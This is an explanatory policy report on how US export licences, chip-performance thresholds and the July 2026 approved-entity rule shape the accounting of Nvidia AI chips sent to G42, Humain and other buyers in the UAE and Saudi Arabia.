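# US Export Conditions and the Accounting of AI Chips in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

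## AI chips, export licences and the Gulf approvals

The United States controls exports of the most powerful AI chips, and since 2025 it has approved large sales of them to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The recipients include the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, the Saudi company Humain, and US companies building data centres in the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, makes these decisions. It writes and enforces controls on goods with both civil and military uses. The approvals depend on security and reporting conditions, which the US government has not published.

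Conditions like these oblige companies to record how many chips arrived, where they are and who is using them. Compute accounting means keeping such a record in a form that others can check. In a national compute registry, the country where the data centre is located keeps the record under its own law. The exporting state tracks only its own goods, mainly to prevent the chips or their computing power from serving China, while a national registry would cover all the chips in the country. The question is whether the exporter's accounting replaces, hinders or helps such a registry.

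### What there is to count

AI chips are physical objects, unlike files, which anyone can copy without removing the original. A factory makes the chips, a server maker mounts them in machines, and the machines stand in a building with a heavy power supply and a cooling plant, where someone with access can count them. In that respect chips resemble nuclear material, for which states already keep accounts that international inspectors check.

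*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in compliance functions, argues that nobody is ever likely to use large numbers of home computers to train a model that is very powerful for its time. Rule-makers can therefore concentrate on counting chips in data centres. According to the paper, it is less clear how well training can be spread over several data centres. If that works well, counting chips site by site understates the computing power one operator controls.

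According to the same paper, the US definition of an AI chip, as BIS revised it in October 2023, covers the right products, since legal workarounds gave way to widespread smuggling. Smuggling is a form of diversion, the movement of chips to an unauthorised place, holder or use, and a good definition does not stop it. To find the missing chips, somebody has to compare records with the machines on site.

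Such a record needs five entries for each batch of hardware: quantity, type, location, holder and user. Take a server with eight Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, in a hall outside Abu Dhabi. An inspector can read the quantity and type off the machine. The location is accurate only until someone moves the server. There may be two holders, if one company owns the server and another runs the building. The user may be a different firm on another continent that rents the server for a month over a network. This is called remote access, and it has no counterpart in nuclear accounting because uranium can't be used over a network. A record that lists the holder but not the user can therefore be accurate and still not show who is training a model on the machines.

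### Total processing performance

Eight H100s and eight chips of an older generation are the same number of objects and very different amounts of computing. US law therefore measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper critical of the controls, quotes the legal definition, which comes to this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second, summed over all its processing units. The TPP formula multiplies by 2 because each of these operations is a multiplication plus an addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each input number. For the H100, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty, gives a peak of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit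 numbers. That figure counts multiplications and additions separately, so MacTOPS is half of it, 494.5, and the TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

Most AI chips run at several bit lengths. The highest resulting TPP counts, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains. The extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data does not count. A chip that does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones has the same TPP at both settings, so the choice of setting does not affect its legal status.

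The control list has an upper and a lower band. The upper band, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The upper band also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the chip, is at least 5.92. The lower band, 3A090.b, covers chips with a density below 5.92 if they have either a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, offers a plausible reason for the density test. Officials may have feared that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers, but a TPP threshold of 1,600 alone would have covered gaming chips that the government did not want to control.

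TPP is useful for accounting because it can be added across chips. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,184, wherever they are installed. BIS also uses such totals. Its regulations, in a copy on CustomsMobile from August 2026, require licence applicants to state the total TPP of each item, chip by chip. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s.

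TPP is still a narrow measure. It leaves out memory, whereas the draft treaty would cover a cluster that exceeds sixteen H100s in either computing capacity or memory. TPP is also a peak rate, so an unused chip has the same TPP as one that has run continuously for a year.

### How a US export control works

BIS's rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts about a transaction that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.

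Whether an export needs a US licence depends partly on the item and its destination. Chips above the thresholds fall under entry 3A090 of the control list, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. These entries cover most of what the EAR call advanced computing items. The EAR also sort countries into Country Groups. A:5 is among the most favoured, D:4 faces restrictions over missile technology, and D:5, which includes China, is under a US arms embargo. The UAE was in D:4 until July 2026. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that in May 2025 exporters needed licences to ship advanced computing items to most countries in the Middle East, which is why G42 and Humain needed approval.

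Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for advanced computing items bound for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. National Law Review (2026) points out that this includes a Chinese-owned data centre in the UAE. Exporters who check only the delivery address will miss the requirement.

If an export requires a licence, the exporter first checks whether a License Exception, a standing permission with its own terms, is available. If none is, the exporter applies for a licence, which usually covers one specific transaction. According to the National Law Review, a licence typically names the items, end users, intermediaries, destinations, quantities, values and period of validity, and any special conditions, such as reporting duties. The licence file therefore already contains much of the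 information in a compute account, at least as a plan, but it doesn't establish whether the chips were later at the licensed destination.

A licence condition is a duty that BIS writes into the licence. BIS's licensing rules require the applicant to tell the consignees and end users in the Gulf which conditions apply to them. Breaking a condition violates the EAR. BIS relies on what the applicant told it, and treats a licence based on a false or misleading statement as void from the day of issue. It can also revoke any licence in whole or in part.

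The EAR also apply abroad. They cover reexports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a country, and some foreign-made products that derive from US technology. BIS can therefore set terms for a chip made in Taiwan and now in Abu Dhabi. But its records cover only shipments that somebody has brought to it. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei chips "risks violating" the EAR, but its records would omit a Huawei chip in the same data hall because no US exporter would have applied for a licence to ship it. A host state that counted everything on its soil would include that chip.

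The term "end user" also may not cover a customer who rents computing power. BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the goods, and such a customer receives no goods. BIS used to advise that a provider of computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the customer, so the service lay outside the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to it. For most of the period of the Gulf approvals, the end user on a licence could therefore be the data-centre company while the user in the accounting sense was its tenant. BIS could regulate the tenant only indirectly, for instance through a condition requiring the data-centre company to screen its customers.

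Export controls depend on someone being able to verify end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep restricted parties off rented chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities, and proposes building the checks into the chips. Security and reporting conditions, an older approach, rely on people filing accurate reports.

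### The Gulf approvals

G42 is an Abu Dhabi group that develops AI and runs data centres. Its cloud unit, Core42, sells computing power. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company that funds AI and the infrastructure for it. Humain is Saudi Arabia's national AI company, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models. The largest project covered here is the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, a planned data-centre complex with 5 gigawatts of power capacity. G42 is to build it, and US companies are to run computing there.

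The main dates are these:

- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for the strongest chips, with allocations by country.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- May 2025: The United States and the UAE agree a framework for cooperation on AI.
- November 2025: The Commerce Department approves chip exports to G42 and Humain, and the United States and Saudi Arabia conclude an AI partnership.
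- July 2026: BIS moves the UAE into Country Group A:5 and lets approved entities there, which it names in a public list, receive advanced computing items without a licence.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips by companies from China and other D:5 countries, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

The Diffusion Rule was formally law for eighteen months, but BIS declined to apply it. Descriptions of the Gulf's position from early 2025 often rely on the rule's country allocations, which never governed a shipment. The allocations would have mattered for accounting, because enforcing them would have required BIS to keep a running total of TPP for each country, close to a national tally held by the US government. The approach that replaced the rule works company by company. The July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the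 United Arab Emirates*, lists approved recipients and sets no total for the UAE.

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, only a few paragraphs long, is the main official source on the November 2025 approvals. It gives the permitted volume as "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips", naming the GB300 model. "Equivalent" implies a conversion rate between chip types. TPP would supply one, but the Department did not say which measure it used. It described the conditions only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements", adding that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them and will monitor compliance. The present tense suggests that some details were still open on the day of the announcement, though this is a guess from the wording.

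BIS chooses whether to keep such terms secret. When it opened a route for certain chip sales to China in January 2026, it published the criteria in the Federal Register, including a cap on shipments at half the volume that goes to US customers and a requirement that the recipient screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. No comparable text is public for the Gulf licences. More specific claims about their terms come from the companies, from officials, or from inferences based on what BIS has required elsewhere.

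## Who may receive the chips, and how many

The November 2025 ceiling of 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 and Humain is the only chip quantity in the US government's announcements. The other chip numbers come from companies and anonymous sources and are given in several units.

### The May 2025 framework

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The US Commerce Department's press release, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that is to cover ten square miles and start with a 1-gigawatt data centre. According to the release, the computing power is reserved for "US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft) and approved cloud providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the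 data centres. The release gives the project's size in gigawatts but not the number of chips.

A fact sheet from the same visit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), adds that the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". It doesn't define "powerful", which could refer to megawatts or computing performance. Checking the commitment would require comparable totals for both countries and a rule for how much of a US data centre counts when the UAE holds only a share. Two weeks later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington mentioned "UAE investment into digital infrastructure in the U.S." but didn't give its size (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

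The deal's best-known term, an annual chip allowance, appears in none of these texts and comes from anonymous sources who described a draft. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, at least until 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would receive 100,000 of them, and US companies the rest. For every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. The draft did not define an advanced AI chip, which a working group was to do later.

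*U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) gave the same annual figure and added that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* soon described the allowance as a "guaranteed import quota" belonging to G42, which would keep 20% for itself. But Reuters and Bloomberg had reported that the terms were still under negotiation and could change, so the allowance is best treated as a reported negotiating position.

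### Licences for US operators in the UAE

The first licences under the agreement went to US companies. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that they covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for customers including Oracle. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), a fuller version of that report, adds that BIS acted after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount in the United States. These plans therefore seem to have influenced when the licences were issued, though the evidence comes from unnamed officials or insiders, and Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes the amount as unspecified. G42 received no licences in this round, but it already had some US hardware because it had obtained licences for Nvidia chips under the Biden administration.

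Microsoft says that licences from the Biden years allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s (the generation before the H100) in the UAE, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. It says the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s in September 2025, in the form of GB300s. Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region* reported in November that Microsoft would install them in its own UAE data centres over the following months.

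Microsoft has given the most exact figures of any operator in the UAE, but they don't show how many chips it has there. Nvidia gives the A100 a peak of 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, equal to about 3.2 A100s, and the H200 computes at the same speed as the H100. Microsoft doesn't state how it converts chips to A100 equivalents. If it uses TPP, its 21,500 equivalents could be anywhere from about 6,800 H100s and H200s to nearly 21,500 A100s.

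### The November 2025 authorisations

The Commerce Department's figure was 35,000 chips for "both companies", which could mean a shared total. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported 35,000 for each company, as did a longer Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. If the figure applies to each company, the two could buy 70,000 in total.

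The approval coincided with Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a strategic AI partnership that includes the supply of advanced semiconductors, and that the prince raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion. The UAE's matching term concerns the size of data centres rather than a sum of money. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, repeated it that day: "What we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US".

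Humain also announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about seventeen times its authorisation. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the plan covers data centres in both Saudi Arabia and the United States, and chips that stay in the United States need no export licence. Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* gives the plan as up to 600,000 units over three years, while Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that Humain expects to need 400,000 over four years. Even if only a quarter of the 600,000 were for Saudi Arabia, Humain would need authorisation for another 115,000 chips.

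Amwal adds that Amazon Web Services is to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia processors in Riyadh. If Amazon imports them under its own licences, they will not count towards Humain's 35,000, and the sum of the published authorisations would understate the number of chips in the country.

### What has arrived

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the company's first shipment of Nvidia's latest AI chips shortly before the end of 2025, as Amwal reported, but gave no number. He gave a figure for a delivery of Qualcomm's older AI100 chips, but Ferreira, in *Qualcomm's 2019-vintage AI100 chip finally scores a major deployment*, reports it as 1,024 "systems" in the headline and 1,024 "chips" in the text. A system can contain several chips. By September 2026 Humain was running Nvidia B300 servers, AMD MI355X processors and Qualcomm accelerators, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's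 Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain's latest order, from October 2026, covers about 27,000 processors: 6,000 B300s from the fourth quarter of 2026, and 21,000 of the next generation, Vera Rubin, from mid-2027. An unnamed US client is to have 50 of the 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin equipment. The Vera Rubin part still depends on final agreements, and the report mentions no new US approval. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) puts Humain's target for 2027 at 1.7 gigawatts of capacity, much more than this order.

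Al Otaiba announced on 9 May 2026 that the first batch of advanced AI chips had arrived in the UAE and that more were on the way (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). The National later identified them as Nvidia chips. Neither report gives a quantity or a recipient. Since Microsoft had been importing Nvidia chips for years, "first" presumably refers to shipments under the 2025 partnership.

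The buildings for the campus are further along. In August 2026 an executive of Khazna, the data-centre company building them, said that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt halls and that customers would get capacity before the end of the year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). The halls belong to Stargate UAE, the campus's 1-gigawatt first phase, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The later phases are still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

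The National cites a Reuters report from September 2026 that the UAE is reworking the 5-gigawatt campus into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, after Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the country in March. Inspectors would then have more sites to visit. An inventory also has to subtract destroyed hardware, which import records do not show.

### One processor or two?

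In Nvidia's catalogue, a GB300 is a module with one general-purpose processor, called Grace, and two Blackwell Ultra AI processors. A standard rack holds 36 modules, or 72 AI processors. Journalists and customers often use "GB300" for a single AI processor, and the Commerce Department's phrase "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)" could mean either. NDTV Profit wrote "processors", while Techzine used "superchips", Nvidia's word for the module.

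Nvidia's published peak for one Blackwell Ultra processor in this module is 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, without the gain from skipping zeros. MacTOPS is half of that, so the calculation is:

TPP = 2 × 7,500 × 4 = 60,000

On 16-bit numbers the peak is 2,500 trillion, which gives a TPP of only 40,000. The higher value counts. An authorisation for 35,000 GB300s then looks like this on the two readings:

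| | 35,000 processors | 35,000 modules |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors | 35,000 | 70,000 |
| Total TPP | 2.1 billion | 4.2 billion |
| H100s with the same TPP | about 132,700 | about 265,400 |
| Price per AI processor, if the total is $1 billion | about $28,600 | about $14,300 |
| Full racks needed | 487 | 973 |

The price row favours the first reading. Press reports in November 2025 valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in March 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, 35,000 processors would cost $1.05 billion to $1.4 billion, and 70,000 would cost at least $2.1 billion. However, a journalist may have arrived at $1 billion by multiplying 35,000 by the usual price of one chip. In that case the estimate shows how the press understood the word "chip" and is not evidence about the licence.

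If G42 had received 100,000 processors a year from 2025 to 2027 under the reported May draft, and each had a TPP of 60,000, the total would have equalled about 1.14 million H100s. That is within Bloomberg's range of 1 to 1.5 million, so people close to the talks may have been counting single processors. That reading is more likely, and the TPP figures in the licence applications would presumably show whether it is correct.

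Microsoft's September approval was small by the same conversion. The TPP of 60,400 A100s equals that of about 5,000 Blackwell Ultra processors, a seventh of what G42 and Humain each received two months later. At Huang's prices, those 5,000 processors would cost at most about $200 million. If Bloomberg's figure of "several billion dollars" is right, most of the autumn licences by value must have gone to other US customers.

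### From chips to megawatts

Server makers rate a full GB300 rack at up to about 140 kilowatts. On the processor reading, G42's 35,000 chips need 487 racks:

487 × 140 kW ≈ 68 MW

Humain's October order gives a similar result. Its first stage allots 14 megawatts to 6,000 B300 processors, or 2.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 35,000 processors would need about 82 megawatts. The difference may come from cooling and networking, which a rack rating leaves out, and from the different server design. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, uses a round figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, which gives 70 megawatts for 35,000 chips.

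G42's authorisation would fill about 7 to 8% of the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE project and about 1.5% of the 5-gigawatt campus. If the licensed quantity refers to modules rather than processors, these shares would double. The first 200 megawatts alone could support between 85,000 and 100,000 processors of this type, well over twice the number G42 may buy. The rest would need other authorisations, such as those of the US companies that are to run computing there.

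The draft's reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year fits the campus much better, since it would add about one gigawatt of chips a year and fill the site in five years. The allowance and the campus may have been sized together. The November approval gives G42 about a third of the yearly share that the draft set aside for it.

### Ceilings in equivalents

A ceiling in GB300 equivalents limits computing power, but an inspector in a data hall counts chips. On the processor reading, G42 could reach its ceiling with 35,000 Blackwell Ultra processors or about 132,700 H100s. The H100 figure assumes that chips are converted by TPP. If they are converted by speed on 16-bit numbers instead, a Blackwell Ultra processor is worth only about 2.5 H100s, and the ceiling falls to about 88,500 H100s, roughly 44,000 fewer under the same licence.

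New chip generations make the problem worse. Humain's October order totals 27,000 processors, well below the November 2025 ceiling of 35,000, but 21,000 of them are the more powerful Vera Rubin processors. If the whole order counts against that ceiling and each B300 counts as one GB300, the order would exceed the ceiling once each Vera Rubin processor counted as more than about 1.4 GB300s, even without the chips Humain already has. It is also unknown whether the US client's share counts against Humain's ceiling or the client's own authorisation.

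Some buyers announce their plans in racks instead of chips. Aleria, another Abu Dhabi AI company, plans to install 28 racks of Vera Rubin systems in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). At 72 processors per rack, that is 2,016 processors. But each processor consists of two large pieces of silicon, and Nvidia for a time named the rack after its 144 pieces. Counting each piece as a chip would bring the total to 4,032.

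The November ceiling also applies to purchases. If G42 scraps a thousand old chips, its inventory shrinks but its purchase total stays the same, so the licence figure becomes a less accurate measure of the chips it holds. A register of arrivals and removals for each chip type can be used to calculate a total at any conversion rate, while a total in equivalents doesn't show which chips it includes. Such a register matters more in the UAE since July 2026, because approved entities there can now import chips without a licence, so no licence ceiling limits their new shipments.

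## From licences to a list of approved entities

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for chips going to the UAE's largest buyers, though chips for Saudi Arabia still need them. BIS can attach licence conditions only to shipments that need a licence, so it can no longer attach them to new shipments to those UAE buyers. The change may also affect whether the conditions on earlier shipments still apply.

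### How BIS issues a licence

The exporter applies for the licence and is responsible for its proper use. *Part 750* of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on processing applications, gives BIS nine days to check an application and either decide it or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If a department doesn't reply in time, BIS assumes it has no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes up through a series of interagency committees and can reach the President.

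The whole process has a 90-day limit, but the clock stops while BIS asks the applicant to accept proposed conditions, and while US officials check the recipient's identity and reliability or seek assurances from the host government about how the buyer will use the goods. If the host government prevents a check, BIS considers that in its decision. In practice, licences can take months and are often late, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

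The exporter may exceed the dollar value on a licence by up to 10%, but not the quantity. BIS states the quantity in the trade's usual unit, so a ceiling like "the equivalent of 35,000" GB300s presumably becomes a number of specific products on the licence.

Licences generally run for four years, so one issued in November 2025 would normally last until November 2029. BIS can extend a licence for a multi-year project. Most changes require a replacement licence, but a consignee can change its address within the same country without telling BIS, and the companies on a licence can usually pass the goods among themselves. Unless a licence condition forbids this, the licence file may show the correct country but the wrong building. The exporter should submit a new application if a company on the licence changes owners, as G42 would if US investors bought it.

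BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and can order back a shipment in transit. The revocation provisions contain no procedure for recovering chips a company has already installed. For those chips, BIS's leverage over the company depends on the conditions, the rest of the EAR and the company's wish to buy more chips.

### The July 2026 rule

Until 10 July 2026 the UAE was in Country Groups D:3, which restricts exports because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4. BIS removed it from both and added it to A:5. Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* (2026) notes that the UAE is the first Arab country with that status. Exporters can now use more License Exceptions for the UAE, including some for military goods and satellites. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the underlying licence requirements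 remain in place, correcting press accounts that called such goods licence-free.

For AI chips, the move to A:5 alone would have had a much larger effect. BIS had been enforcing the licence requirement for the strongest chips only for destinations in D:1 (countries of national security concern), D:4 and D:5, and for Chinese-owned and similar companies elsewhere. With the UAE out of D:4, almost any other company there could have bought any number of chips without a licence. BIS prevented this by keeping the requirement for the UAE and exempting a list of approved entities.

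It did so on an odd legal basis. For chips in the upper band, 3A090.a, the law firm Covington explains that BIS relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it otherwise declined to enforce. For the lower band, 3A090.b, it named the UAE in the regulation. Once BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November, the upper band needed a new basis. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule contains a separate licence requirement for the UAE, again with an exception for pre-approved entities, so the July arrangement continues. The text of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", which is hard to reconcile with BIS's use of that rule's licence requirement for the UAE from July to November.

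The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee, meaning the party abroad that finally receives the goods, and all end users are on the list. If Core42 buys servers for its own data hall, the exporter needs no licence. If an unlisted company will operate some of them, the exporter needs a licence for that shipment. The same requirement covers transfers within the UAE, so Core42 cannot sell its servers to an unlisted company there without a licence. The test does not cover the purchaser or, under BIS's traditional definition of an end user, customers who rent the servers over a network.

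### Who is on the list

The list is Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. As BIS published it in the Federal Register in July, it gives this picture:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | License Exception STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
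| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review licence applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies | Only if BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them | Not applicable |

License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) covers many sensitive goods besides chips and has its own conditions and record-keeping duties. BIS let the US companies use it partly so that they could import security equipment for their data centres, such as thermal cameras. Steptoe, another law firm, points out that G42 and Core42 can't use it. G42 may therefore need a licence for these cameras, even though it didn't need one for the chips they protect.

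The approval of government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors. The defence ministry can therefore import AI chips without a licence, but a state-owned company can't unless BIS lists it separately. BIS approved all subsidiaries of the eight US companies, but its G42 entry names only the holding company and G42 Cloud Technology. Core42 has its own entry, and G42's approval doesn't extend to the rest of the group.

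BIS marked the address column for G42 and Core42 "reserved" instead of listing any addresses. According to a note, approved recipients may receive goods at any of their addresses in the UAE. The note refers to License Exception STA, which neither company has, but BIS presumably meant it to cover chips as well. The list therefore doesn't show where the two companies may hold chips. BIS expects the wider exceptions to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, across all kinds of goods, and it will lose the record that each application would have created.

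A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, normally a written answer to a question about the rules. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to tell the company. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which may review any licence application, have no stated role in the decision. For companies seeking License Exception STA, the rule requires a case-by-case assessment of US interests that includes the applicant's compliance record. It mentions no standard commitments, but BIS could ask a company for some in private before approving it. The Abu Dhabi company Aleria was not on the July list, so the supplier of its planned Vera Rubin racks would need a licence unless BIS has since approved Aleria.

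Newly listed companies will also have fewer mandatory filings with the US committee that reviews foreign investment, according to Egan, Leiter and colleagues in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*.

BIS devoted one sentence to MGX, promising to look favourably on applications for semiconductors and servers that involve the company. But MGX still needs licences, and BIS can attach conditions to them, so on paper MGX could have stricter duties than G42.

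### BIS's reasons and the objections

In the rule, BIS gives mainly diplomatic, military and commercial reasons. The UAE became a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and BIS writes that it "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) identifies the operation as the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. BIS also cites the UAE's position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Two other reasons relate more directly to diversion. BIS describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, and BIS has an export control officer in the country who works with local authorities.

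Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the decision corrupt on the day BIS announced it. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, explains her objection. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. Warren also pointed to a 49% stake in World Liberty bought by the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX, and to the $263 million that President Trump made from the deal. She called on Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, to testify. CNBC notes that the rule itself contains no evidence that these dealings influenced it. According to the Hindustan Times, Kessler told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives.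 The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

Apart from the question of motive, Warren cited reported concerns that technology would reach China. Mail.ru's Russian summary of a *Politico* article says that Commerce staff advised against easing controls on the UAE in 2025. They reportedly warned that G42 used Huawei equipment and had poorly protected systems that outsiders could enter. The summary relays anonymous sources at second hand and confuses the heads of G42 and Core42, so its details may be unreliable. If the staff did give that warning, BIS's published reasons don't address it. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly told the Journal that the UAE's help against Iran doesn't show that it can keep a data centre secure.

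### "U.S. companies" by April 2027

G42 and Core42 received their status for 270 days. In its introduction to the rule, BIS writes that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply through the advisory-opinion process to keep it. A note to the list itself contains no such test. It provides that the authorisation expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. (Egan and colleagues give the date as 10 April, but the rule has 6 April.)

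The two passages don't quite match. Under the note's wording, G42 could become a US company and still lose its status if BIS gave no notice. Covington reads the two passages together and concludes that the authorisations expire unless the companies become US companies first. If G42 remains an Emirati company, it can apply for approval like anyone else. It would have to apply by about 7 March to get a decision by the deadline, assuming BIS decides within its 30 days.

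BIS did not define "U.S. companies". Export control experts told EnterpriseAM in November 2026 that they had never seen such language in a rule of this kind. Incorporating in a US state might be enough to qualify, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake to a US company or put its most sensitive operations under US control with a separate board. BIS did not use the obvious term, "U.S.-headquartered", although it uses that term for the eight American companies in the same rule.

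The available evidence points towards a sale. According to people familiar with the discussions cited in the Hindustan Times text, Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become mostly US-owned. EnterpriseAM says Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority interest. G42 hasn't confirmed this. It told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial ties to the United States through partnerships, shareholders and US-based entities, and declined to comment further on regulatory or corporate plans. BIS did not respond to EnterpriseAM's questions.

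Experts also disagree about the purpose of the deadline. It may be a checkpoint in case evidence emerges that technology is reaching China. It could equally be leverage in talks about the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The Trump administration has also taken stakes in companies it regards as strategic, such as Intel, and may want something similar here. The text of the rule is consistent with all of these motives, and each could have played a part.

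American ownership would reduce G42's appeal. The company sells "sovereign AI", computing that governments can use while keeping legal and political control over it. Under US law, investigators with a warrant can obtain data from US companies wherever it is stored, and Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch. American ownership would also give US investigators another way to obtain G42's records of who uses its chips.

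### What happens to the old conditions

The July rule sets no security or reporting terms for approved entities' chips. A server that reached Core42 under the exemption in August 2026 therefore came with no licence conditions. Chips that arrived earlier under licences came with conditions, which presumably still apply.

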